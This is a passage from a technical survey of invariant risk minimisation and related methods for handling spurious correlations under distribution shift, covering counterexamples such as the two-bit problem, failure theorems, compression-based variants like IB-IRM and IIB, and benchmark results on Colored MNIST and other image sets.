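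An encoder that sees the whole image can do better by using the colour to cancel the correlation. When the digit's class and colour disagree, it outputs the class. When they agree, it outputs the class with probability 74% and the opposite class otherwise. The output then matches the colour half the time and is independent of it. It predicts the label correctly for 59.4% of the training images, and no prediction independent of colour can do better. Predicting from the digit alone is right for 75%.

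At test, this output would be right 79% of the time. This is better than using the digit alone, because the encoder gives the digit less weight only when the colour supports it, which helps when the colours reverse. In an environment where colour matched the label 90% of the time, its accuracy would be 58%. Exact independence from the nuisance therefore does not make accuracy stable across environments.

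Separation, I(z;s|y) = 0, avoids the problem. Among images with the same label, digit and colour are independent, so z can keep all the information about the digit but has to drop the colour. A z that contains the colour violates separation from s by 0.61 bit, 42 times the 0.014 bit by which it violates separation from the environment label e.

Kaur and colleagues trained a network this way, using an MMD penalty like the VFAE's but comparing colours only among images that share a label and an environment. The network reached 70.4% on Colored MNIST, close to the 75% that is possible without colour. None of the fourteen other methods got above 50.0%, but they had only environment labels, so the comparison mostly shows the value of recording the nuisance.

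They made a fairer comparison on small NORB, a collection of pictures of toys, in which the category of the toy was correlated with the lighting. Here every version of the penalty had the recorded lighting available:

| What the penalty makes independent of lighting | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
| --- | --- |
| All images pooled | 72.7% |
| Images from the same environment | 76.2% |
| Images with the same label | 79.7% |
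| Images with the same label and environment | 85.4% |
| No penalty (ordinary training) | 65.5% |

Even requiring plain independence improved accuracy by 7 points over ordinary training, but comparing images within a label and environment improved it by almost 20. When Kaur and colleagues increased the weight of an unsuitable penalty, accuracy fell below 40%. With the suitable penalty, accuracy was not sensitive to the weight.

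Conditioning on the environment as well as the label added 5.7 points on small NORB but only 0.7 on Colored MNIST. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to each small NORB domain containing different toys, so that the shapes vary with the environment. The shapes also vary with the environment in the version of the coloured digits where digit frequencies change. In all three versions, the colour depends only on the label and the environment, so digit and colour are independent among images that share both. If the colour were recorded, one criterion could therefore work on all three versions, which no criterion based on e alone can do.

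This still depends on how the nuisance is related to the label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is correct for every such relationship. If the nuisance and the label share a hidden cause, for example, the right condition is plain independence, not independence conditional on the label. They also show that we can't, in general, tell from the data which relationship holds, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

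### When the environments are too alike

Every criterion based on environment labels needs environments that differ in the right way. On coloured digits, Zhou and colleagues varied the gap between the training environments in how often colour contradicts the label. IRM's accuracy on the worst group of test images was 61% with no gap and 84% with a gap of 80 percentage points.

Ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. A gap of 80 points means that colour mostly follows the label in one environment and mostly contradicts it in another, so the two correlations largely cancel in the pooled data. IRM's 7-point lead with no gap is harder to explain, because identical environments contain no information about which feature is stable. The lead probably came from some other effect of the penalty.

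In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, variety also mattered more than quantity. Raising their measure of variety from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified stable features from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. The number of environments can still be a limit. Their theorem for linear models assumes that every spurious direction varies, which takes at least one more environment than there are such directions. Ten independent nuisance factors would require eleven environments, although fewer can be enough when the variation has a simpler structure. *Against All Likelihood* points out that there is no general recipe for choosing environments.

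Federici and colleagues discuss the extreme case in which every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. All three criteria, not just the conditional entropy bottleneck, then give the same score to a z that stores the animal and a z that stores the ground. The two have the same joint distribution with y and e, so no penalty computed from these variables can distinguish them, however many photographs there are.

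Recording the ground as s does not help either. Because s always matches the label, independence would leave no information about the animal in z, and any z would satisfy separation, including one that stores only the ground.

A picture of a cow on sand breaks the tie, whether it is photographed or made by editing. Wang and Veitch prove that training on edited pictures recovers the best predictor unaffected by the nuisance, whatever the causal structure. The proof assumes that the network treats all edited versions of a picture alike, and that the edits cover every value of the nuisance without changing anything else. In practice, someone has to know which edits are harmless. Changing a bird's colour, for example, may turn it into a different species.

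## Where invariant risk minimisation selects the wrong features

IRM can select the wrong features even with unlimited data and environments that vary the right nuisance. Kamath and colleagues showed this for IRMv1 in a problem with two binary inputs, small enough to solve by hand. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed that the principle itself can fail when there are too few environments or the test data lie far from the training data.

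### Two bits and an extra solution

The two-bit problem is a version of Colored MNIST that replaces each image with two bits. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The stable bit x₁ stands for the digit and has correlation r₁ with y in every environment. The unstable bit x₂ stands for the colour, and its correlation with y, rₑ, varies between environments. Among examples with the same label, the two bits are independent. A correlation of 0.8 means a bit matches the label 90% of the time.

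For a predictor f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the squared error in environment e is

a² + b² + 2ab·r₁rₑ − 2a·r₁ − 2b·rₑ + 1

IRMv1 tests whether rescaling f would lower this error. It would not if E[f²] = E[fy], which means

a² + b² + 2ab·r₁rₑ = a·r₁ + b·rₑ

Collecting the terms that contain rₑ gives

(a² + b² − a·r₁) + rₑ·b(2a·r₁ − 1) = 0

If this holds for two different values of rₑ, then a² + b² − a·r₁ and b(2a·r₁ − 1) must both be zero, and the equation holds in every other environment too. One solution is b = 0 and a = r₁, which uses only the stable bit. Another is a = b = 0, which always predicts zero. But there is also

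a = 1/(2r₁), b² = 1/2 − 1/(4r₁²)

and this solution uses the unstable bit. It exists with a nonzero b only if r₁ is above 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the stable bit has to match the label more than 85% of the time. In Colored MNIST the digit matches the label 75% of the time, r₁ is 0.5, and the formula for b² gives a negative number. The best-known test of IRMv1 therefore doesn't contain this trap.

Kamath and colleagues use an example with r₁ = 0.8, training environments with rₑ = 0.6 and 0.5, and a test environment with rₑ = −0.8. The algebra gives these squared errors:

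| Predictor | a | b | Average training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Stable bit only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Extra solution | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Kamath and colleagues halve the squared error, so their figures are half as large. They print 0.28 for ERM on the test environment, where their own predictor gives 0.30.)

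The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the last three predictors, so when the penalty weight λ is large, IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training error, which is the extra solution. This solution relies on the unstable bit even more than the ERM predictor does. As λ increases from zero, the learned predictor moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the extra solution, and the test error rises. Adding environments helps only if they bring the average rₑ below about 0.42.

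The extra solution passes because two errors cancel. In the first training environment, its output is ±0.96 when the bits agree, but the average label is only ±0.95, so the predictor is slightly overconfident. When the bits disagree, the output is ±0.29 and the average label is ±0.38, so the predictor is underconfident. Rescaling f would improve predictions for one group of examples and worsen them for the other by the same amount. In the second environment, the errors have different sizes but also cancel.

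The original IRM condition compares the average label at each value of z separately, so these mistakes cannot cancel. Kamath and colleagues prove that, with any two different environments, only the stable bit and the zero predictor satisfy the condition. The failure in this example therefore comes from IRMv1's rescaling test, not the IRM condition.

### Confidence, accuracy and sampling noise

In this example, ERM, the stable-bit predictor and the extra solution are all right 90% of the time in every environment, because a is larger than b and so the sign of f always follows the stable bit. But the extra solution is overconfident in the test environment. When the two bits agree there, both labels are equally likely, yet it still outputs 0.96.

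The problem also occurs with the logistic loss, which is more common than squared error for classifiers. Kamath and colleagues found similar extra solutions with this loss when the stable bit matches the label more than about 92% of the time.

They also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these correlations, running each method 100 times with random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test error than ERM. On the new version the two were about equal, although according to the algebra IRMv1 should be worse. The failure was more visible in a network that processes the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

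Even the unrestricted version of IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the average label is 0.3x₁ given x₁ and 0.3x₂ given x₂ in every environment. The label's relation to x₁ and x₂ together changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. Predicting from x₁ always gives a squared error of 0.94. Predicting from x₂ gives a lower error where x₂ is rarely zero, but the error rises towards 1 where x₂ is nearly always zero. If x₂ is rarely zero in all the training environments, IRM selects x₂, which in the worst case is no better than always predicting zero.

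These results assume unlimited data, and finite samples make IRM harder to use. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and shifted each match rate by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might. After the shifts, the only predictor they found with a penalty of exactly zero was the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 still worked at moderate values of λ, but its output collapsed to zero at large ones. A user therefore needs a λ large enough for the penalty to outweigh the training loss but small enough to allow for sampling noise.

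### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the two bits with many hidden features. As in the linear guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues, u stands for the stable features and v for the unstable ones. The analysis makes these assumptions:

- The label y is −1 or 1, with the same frequencies in every environment.
- Given y, the stable features are Gaussian with mean y·μ and a fixed variance.
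- Given y, the unstable features are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², both of which depend on the environment.
- The image x is a function of u and v from which both can be recovered.
- Each environment supplies unlimited data.

Suppose x is a linear function of u and v, where v contains d unstable features. If there are more than d training environments, any linear encoder that satisfies the IRM condition with a nonzero classifier does not use v, except in degenerate cases. If there are d or fewer environments and their means μₑ are linearly independent, some encoder that uses v also satisfies the condition and has a lower loss than the best predictor based on u, so IRM selects the wrong encoder.

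For example, suppose there are two unstable features, each with variance 1. Their means are 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum is equally informative in both, with mean 3y and variance 2. For a Gaussian feature like this, the best classifier weight is twice the mean (at y = 1) divided by the variance, which is 3 in both environments. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant. A more flexible classifier would not help, because the average label given the sum is the same in both environments.

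Suppose there is also one stable feature, with mean y and variance 1, and that the labels are balanced. The stable feature alone gives the wrong label for 16% of images. Together with the sum, it is wrong for only 1%, so IRM selects both. If both unstable features later reverse, with means −2y and −y, this predictor is wrong for 93% of images, while the stable feature alone is still wrong for 16%. A third training environment in which both unstable features have mean 2y would have shown that the sum is unstable, because the best weight on the sum there is 4.

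The unstable features can predict the training labels without the stable one. In the example, a predictor using only the sum misclassifies 1.7% of the training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, if the unstable signal is strong enough, a predictor using only v can satisfy the IRM condition and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor.

This theorem requires far fewer environments than the earlier guarantee. For images with 1,000 inputs made from 10 stable and 20 unstable features, 21 environments are enough, whereas the earlier guarantee needed more than 1,090 for an encoder of rank 10. This theorem also shows what happens with 20 or fewer, which the earlier one did not. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more unstable features than environments, and under the linear model invariant risk minimisation would then fail.

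### Invariant only near the training data

In the linear case, each new environment rules out some wrong predictors. This reasoning breaks down when x can be any invertible function of u and v and the encoder can be any nonlinear function. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that behaves differently in different regions:

- Around each training environment's mean μₑ, and around its mirror image −μₑ, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all the unstable features from that environment.
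- If an image's v falls inside one of the balls, output only u.
- If it falls outside all of them, output both u and v.

The classifier on top uses the weights that ERM would choose. For almost all training images it receives only the stable features, so the predictor looks invariant and its IRM penalty is close to zero. Suppose there are 100 unstable features, each with variance 1. The v of a typical image lies about 10 units from its mean. If the balls have radius 14, the theorem's bound implies that fewer than 10 in a million training images fall outside them.

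Images from a distant test environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor treats them just as ERM would. With ten training environments, if the new mean lies at least 45 units from every μₑ and −μₑ, it and the ERM predictor agree on more than 99.9% of the test images. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that both are wrong on about 97% of these images when the training environments are similar enough for one classifier of v to work in all of them and the correlations reverse strongly enough at test.

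The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Gradient descent seems unlikely to produce an encoder that switches abruptly at the edge of a ball. But the objective barely penalises this predictor, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that telling it apart from the truly invariant one would take a number of examples exponential in the number of unstable features.

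Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the encoder memorise them. In the coloured digits, red and green versions of every digit appear in all the environments and only their frequencies change, so the theorem does not contradict IRMv1's success there. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a more recent guarantee that also depends on distance. It bounds the test error using the gap between the test environment and the nearest training environment, and assumes that the classifier's output changes gradually with z.

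### Changing the penalty

Increasing λ cannot remove the extra solution from the two-bit problem, because that solution has a lower training error than the stable bit and the same zero penalty. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) adds a second penalty, the risk variance used in the comparison on coloured digits. This works because, wherever the IRMv1 penalty is zero, the squared error is 1 − a·r₁ − b·rₑ, which varies between environments unless b is zero. In the two-bit problem, the extra solution has an error of 0.30 in one environment and 0.33 in the other, while the stable bit has an error of 0.36 in both.

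Chen and colleagues prove that the combination recovers the right set of predictors in every two-bit problem where the stable bit is equally reliable in all environments. The second penalty needs its own weight, so they adjust the weights during training, looking for a compromise in which no objective can improve without making another worse.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes MRI, which keeps the average output for a given label the same across environments, whereas IRM keeps the average label for a given output the same. MRI's condition is a weaker form of separation because it compares only averages. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires E[fy] to be equal in all environments. In the two-bit problem, E[fy] is a·r₁ + b·rₑ, so the condition holds only if b is zero, which removes the extra solution.

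For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every unstable feature if there are more environments than unstable features and the average of v·y differs between environments in enough directions. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they do not assume binary labels or Gaussian noise, but they do require the frequencies of the labels and of the stable features to be the same in every environment. The method would therefore suit the original coloured digits but not the version in which some digits are more common in one environment.

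They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit predicts the label more reliably than in the original. The loss is log-loss, so always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

| Training method | Test loss | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1 | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1 | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM with colour made uninformative | 0.24 | 94% |

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 have almost the same accuracy, but IRMv1 has a much higher loss. Huh and Baidya explain this with the two-bit model, where a predictor's accuracy does not depend on how much it uses the colour, as long as the digit has the larger weight.

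The figures for both methods come from an optimiser that tracks accumulated violations of the condition, so it can use a moderate penalty weight. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to outputs near zero, and its accuracy in this test was 52%. MRI-v1 reached 86%. Neither method clearly beat ERM on the camera-trap pictures or VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections. Huh and Baidya attribute this to environments that overlap too little, which is also the situation in the nonlinear theorem.

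The most direct response to the two-bit example is to allow a nonlinear classifier. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called BLOC-IRM. At each step, the method makes a small, separate update to the classifier for each environment and averages the results into one shared classifier. It then trains the encoder to reduce both the loss and its gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights, not just a scaling factor.

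On coloured digits with the correlations from the two-bit example, BLOC-IRM averaged 84.2% accuracy, ERM 83.1% and IRMv1 76.9%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BLOC-IRM's advantage over ERM is small. The extra solution alone can't explain IRMv1's low accuracy, because all these predictors would score 90% in the two-bit model. Imperfect training must explain at least part of the gap.

### Changing the training and the tests

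Some of IRMv1's apparent weaknesses come from how people train it. The original experiment used all 50,000 training images in every step, and most later work copied this. Zhang and colleagues instead used batches of about 1,000. They measured accuracy in 19 test environments, where the colour contradicts the label in 5% to 95% of images. IRMv1's average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the gap between its best and worst environments fell from 3.4 points to 2.0. Six related methods also improved.

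The comparison somewhat favours the small batches, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for them but kept the original settings for the large ones. It also doesn't justify using very small batches, because random variation inflates their penalty.

Testing in many environments matters more than one would expect from these small gains. When the colour contradicts the label 90% of the time, as in the usual test, a variant called IRM-Game beats Fishr, and Fishr beats IRMv1. When the colour contradicts the label less than 40% of the time, the order reverses. A predictor that has learned to use the colour in the opposite direction can therefore score well in a single test environment.

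The gains were small on more realistic pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA photos, with hair colour as the spurious feature. ERM averaged 72.4%, IRMv1 72.5% and BLOC-IRM 73.4%.

### Checking confidence across environments

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in several environments at once is free of spurious correlations. The extra two-bit solution would fail this test because calibration is checked separately at each level of confidence, and the solution is overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they disagree.

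*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares the calibration of ERM and five versions of IRM. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 was more consistently calibrated between training and test environments than ERM, and a larger λ improved its test calibration. On three other data sets, the result was the opposite. On the VLCS photographs, test accuracy was 70.0% for ERM and 67.7% for IRMv1, and the variance of the calibration error between environments was 18 for ERM and 66 for IRMv1. A version of IRM with an added information bottleneck had the lowest variance on two of these three data sets.

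Yoshida and Naganuma's measure averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so two environments can have equal calibration errors even if the model is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. They assume that modern networks are generally overconfident, which would make this rare. That assumption fails for the extra two-bit solution, which has errors in both directions.

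### Repairs and diagnoses from 2025 and 2026

*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies a version of IRM to editing models that process both images and text. Its penalty uses the average absolute size of the gradient instead of the squared gradient. The paper gives an example in which no fixed penalty weight λ achieves the best worst-case loss, then proves that a λ that varies with the model's parameters can. Finding such a λ during training is harder than proving that it exists.

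*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) examines how the penalty acts when a network's weights are still small. In a two-layer model, the effective weight on a feature is the product of one weight from each layer. The part of the loss that rewards using the feature is proportional to this product, but the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to its square. For any fixed λ, the penalty therefore becomes negligible relative to the reward as the weights approach zero. It can limit how much a network uses an unstable feature but can't stop the network from starting to use it. The variance penalty behaves the same way if a network that ignores the input has equal losses in all environments.

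An experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* shows that a penalty can also be too strong. In a text classification task where the shortcut was actors' names, raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced a measure of the model's sensitivity to the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but it also lowered accuracy on shifted data from 74.5% to 70.4%. A single λ could not suit both classes, because at the highest setting the model overcorrected for positive texts, so that the names pushed its prediction the other way, while some of the original effect remained for negative texts.

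*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, an extension of IRM for data without environment labels. ZIN uses auxiliary information about each example to learn how to divide the data into environments. It assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of distinct underlying ones, so it still needs real differences in the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose sources differ between training and testing, cites evidence that IRM's performance also depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is, which limits its advantage over ERM in practice.

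## Adding compression to invariant risk minimisation

IRMv1 fails on the two-bit problem because its penalty is a weak test of the IRM condition. The condition is also too weak when the stable features completely determine the label, as an animal's shape does in a clear photograph. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analysed this case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and added to IRM a penalty on the entropy of z, a simple form of the information bottleneck. They call the combination IB-IRM, and ordinary training with only the compression penalty IB-ERM.

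### Fully and partially informative features

Let u stand for the stable features of an image. They are fully informative if the rest of the image adds nothing about the label once u is known, and partially informative if it does:

fully informative: I(x;y|u) = 0

partially informative: I(x;y|u) > 0

In photographs of cows and camels, the animal's shape is fully informative about the label if the annotators looked only at the animal. The background is still correlated with the label, but only through the animal. In Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative because the colour follows the final label, including its random flips. In the pooled training data, colour adds 0.30 bit of information about the label beyond what the digit provides. The animal's shape can also be only partially informative if the animal is so blurred that the annotator guessed from the background.

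Ahuja and colleagues believe that blurred cases are rare and that most data labelled by people have fully informative features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also treats fully informative features as one of the most canonical cases. If that is right, the best-known test of IRM represents the less common situation.

### Why the IRM condition does not exclude the ground

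If the animal's shape determines the label in every country, a representation z that contains both the shape and the ground satisfies the IRM condition, and adding more countries does not change this.

For example, let x₁ be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let x₂ be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A classifier computes the score a·x₁ + b·x₂ and predicts "cow" if it is positive. Whenever a is larger than |b|, the classifier makes no errors in any country, so no other classifier can do better. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a cow on sand scores 0.5 and is classified correctly. But if a desert much brighter than any in the training data gives x₂ = −3, a cow there scores −0.5 and is classified as a camel.

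The failure thus occurs only when the spurious feature takes new values in the test data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of features in the test data can also occur in training, even when the classifier relies partly on the ground.

The penalty in IRMv1 has the same weakness. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the summed training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes as the predictions are rescaled. With fully informative features, training can bring the loss close to zero, which makes the penalty small whether or not z contains the ground.

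### Choosing the representation with the lowest entropy

Compression can exclude the ground because storing it takes extra bits. If cows and camels are equally common and the ground matches the animal in 90% of pictures, the possible representations compare as follows:

| What z keeps | Training errors | Entropy of z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal and ground | 0% | 1.47 bits |
| Ground only | 10% | 1 bit |
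| Animal only | 0% | 1 bit |

Only the animal gives both zero errors and the lowest entropy. This choice does not depend on the IRM condition, but the condition is still necessary for partially informative features, because compression alone drops the digit before the colour in the original Colored MNIST.

A data set can need both penalties. Suppose that hurried annotators mislabel some of the animals, and that each file carries a tag that usually matches the recorded label y, more reliably in one country than in the other. The tag reveals some of the annotators' mistakes, so it adds information about y that the animal does not. The IRM condition excludes the tag because its reliability varies between the countries. Compression excludes the ground, which the IRM condition allows, because the ground adds nothing about y once the animal is known.

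The full method therefore minimises the entropy of the predictor's output while keeping the average error below a threshold and the classifier optimal in every training environment.

### The guarantee for linear classifiers

For fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues make these assumptions, in which v stands for the spurious features:

- The label is 1 if a fixed weighted sum of u is positive and 0 otherwise. It then flips with a probability q below one half, which is the same in every environment.
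- The input x is an invertible linear mixture of u and v.
- In training, u is bounded and stays a minimum distance from the boundary between the labels.
- Every value of u in the test data can also occur in training. The values of v are unrestricted.
- In each training environment, v is a linear function of u plus continuous, bounded noise with mean zero.

Any linear score computed from u and v is then a weighted sum of u plus a noise term. If the score has the correct sign for every possible training input, it keeps that sign when the noise is removed, since the noise can be positive or negative. Removing the noise also lowers the entropy. The accurate predictor with the lowest entropy therefore does not use v, and it stays correct on test data because the test values of u also appeared in training.

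This argument doesn't use the environments, so IB-ERM has the same guarantee as IB-IRM. Both require the error threshold to be set to exactly q, which a user would rarely know. The assumption about u is also restrictive, but Ahuja and colleagues prove that some restriction is unavoidable. If u can take arbitrary new values, several boundaries fit the training data equally well, and no deterministic method is guaranteed to choose the right one.

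For partially informative features, Ahuja and colleagues' theorem covers linear regression with more than 2d environments in general position, where d is the number of inputs. Under these conditions, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. They recommend IB-IRM when the type of features is unknown, because it is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases.

### Variance as a substitute for entropy

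The entropy of a continuous vector is hard to compute, so training uses an upper bound. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which for a single number gives

h(z) ≤ ½ log(2πe·Var(z))

IB-IRM replaces the entropy with the variance and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ + λ·(IRMv1 gradient)² + γ·Var(z)]

Setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM, and setting γ to zero gives IRMv1.

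In the example with x₁ and x₂, preferring the lower variance leads to the right choice. The weights (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) both give every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side. When animal and ground agree in 90% of pictures, the variance of the score is 1 for (1, 0) and 3.7 for (1.5, 0.5). But the variance also falls when the network shrinks all its outputs, which doesn't discard any feature.

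Ordinary gradient descent eventually stops using the ground in this example too, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate the effect of the compression penalty for 90% agreement and γ = 0.58. By the time the penalty has reduced the weight on the ground to a thousandth of the weight on the animal, the ratio of the two weights without the penalty is still at least 0.09.

### Results on linear problems and images

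Ahuja and colleagues first tested the methods on a set of small linear problems. The regression row gives the mean squared error and the other rows give the share of wrong answers. The last column is for a model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

| Problem and number of environments | Stable features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | No spurious correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
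| Regression, 3 | partial | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels, 3 | full | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, 6 | full | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% | 0% |
| Features caused by the label, 3 | partial | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 1% |
| Features caused by the label, 6 | partial | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% | 1% |

The cows and camels here are vectors in which the background signal is a hundred times stronger than the animal signal. Compression alone solves this problem almost completely, but with six environments, adding the IRMv1 penalty removes nearly all the benefit. Tuning may be part of the reason, since IB-IRM has two penalty weights to set and the search tried 20 random settings.

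The image experiments included the original Colored MNIST and a version with ten labels, one for each digit. In the second, each digit has its own colour. Every image in one training environment has the colour that matches its digit. In the other training environment, 90% of images do, and the rest have random colours. All test images have random colours. There is no label noise, so the digit fully determines the label.

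| Data set (accuracy, %) | ERM | IB-ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-label coloured digits | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 2.0 |
| COCO | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

On the ten-label digits, compression added more than 11 points of accuracy, while the IRMv1 penalty added almost nothing. IB-ERM still scored 27 points below a network trained on randomly coloured digits, which reached 99.0%. Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the ideal model on data of this kind, which is true for the linear cows-and-camels data but not for these digits.

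On the original Colored MNIST, the gains came from the IRMv1 penalty, and IB-ERM scored no better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings for these results using data from the test environment. When they used only the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. On the ten-label digits, both ways of choosing settings gave about the same results. This is probably because, when the features are fully informative, the correct rule is also the most accurate one in training, so ordinary validation does not select against it.

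Compression alone (IB-ERM) also beat the combination (IB-IRM) on both sets of photographs. Terra Incognita contains Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, with one location held out for testing. IB-ERM's 6.6-point gain over ERM is weak evidence because it comes from only three runs and that single location. The COCO images show ten kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of training images and unfamiliar colours at test. IB-ERM beat IB-IRM by 6.6 points on these images. Both penalty weights were fixed at 1, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help the combination.

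IB-IRM did better than other versions of IRM in Yoshida and Naganuma's calibration tests, but they write that no version generally beats well-tuned ERM in accuracy on new environments.

### The invariant information bottleneck

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, combine the same two ideas without the gradient penalty. Their method, IIB, maximises

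I(z;y) − λ·I(y;e|z) − β·I(x;z)

The outer terms are the variational information bottleneck, which IIB trains with the usual bounds. The middle term is the violation of sufficiency, which equals

I(y;e|z) = H(y|z) − H(y|z,e)

Two classifiers estimate this difference. One predicts y from z, and the other predicts y from z and the environment label. If adding the label lowers the loss, z violates sufficiency, and the encoder is trained to reduce the gap between the two losses. In the two-country example, a z that stores only the ground gives a loss of 0.6098 bit without the country and 0.5955 bit with it, a gap of 0.014 bit.

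Unlike the IRMv1 penalty, this test would detect the extra two-bit solution, because it checks each value of z separately. But it depends on two trained networks, and if the classifier that receives e is undertrained, the measured gap will be too small, just as a weak adversary can miss leaked information.

Li and colleagues expect compression to help when there are too few environments to expose every spurious feature, because the method should keep only the smallest set of features that predicts well. This reasoning assumes that the stable feature predicts best. In the earlier example, predicting from the sum of the two unstable features gave far fewer training errors than predicting from the stable feature, so a method that could keep only the sum or the stable feature would keep the sum.

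On the ten-label digits, IIB reached 74.2 ± 4.8%, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM, a difference well within the variation between runs. The baselines are also uncertain, because the paper lists ERM at 11.2% on this task, where Ahuja and colleagues report 60.3%. Li and colleagues also added coloured lines to small photographs from CIFAR-10. Half of the training images in each class had that class's pattern of lines, and the test images had no lines. IIB scored 71.0%, IB-ERM 69.7%, IB-IRM 65.8%, ERM 65.6% and IRM 42.7%, so compression alone again did better than compression with the gradient penalty.

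The paper also reports results for IIB with each penalty removed in turn, but it gives the same test accuracies, 69.5% and 66.9%, and the same error margins for both the digits and the photographs. At least one pair is probably a copying mistake, so these figures can't show which penalty matters more.

On seven standard image collections, with settings chosen without test data, IIB averaged 64.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for ERM, 62.0% for IRM and 64.0% for the best of the other methods. The comparison did not include IB-ERM or IB-IRM. The compression weight β needs careful tuning, because raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 on rotated digits lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%.

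In *Coping with Change*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023) apply IRM with compression to photographs of similar-looking species. These photographs usually come as a single training set, so they create environments by clustering the images according to the features of a standard network. They replace the variance with an entropy estimate based on the similarities between images in a batch. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, but the clusters are not guaranteed to differ in how reliable the spurious features are.

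### When the spurious feature is the simpler one

Compression helps in the cows and camels example because encoding the animal takes no more bits than encoding the ground. However, Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, construct an example where the spurious feature has lower entropy than the invariant one and also predicts the training labels perfectly.

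In one example, the stable feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and the label is 1 when the value is positive. The spurious feature is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. Both features allow perfect prediction in both environments, so both satisfy the IRM condition. The stable feature has an entropy of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits and the spurious one has 1 bit. IB-IRM therefore selects the spurious feature, and if its sign reverses at test time, every prediction is wrong.

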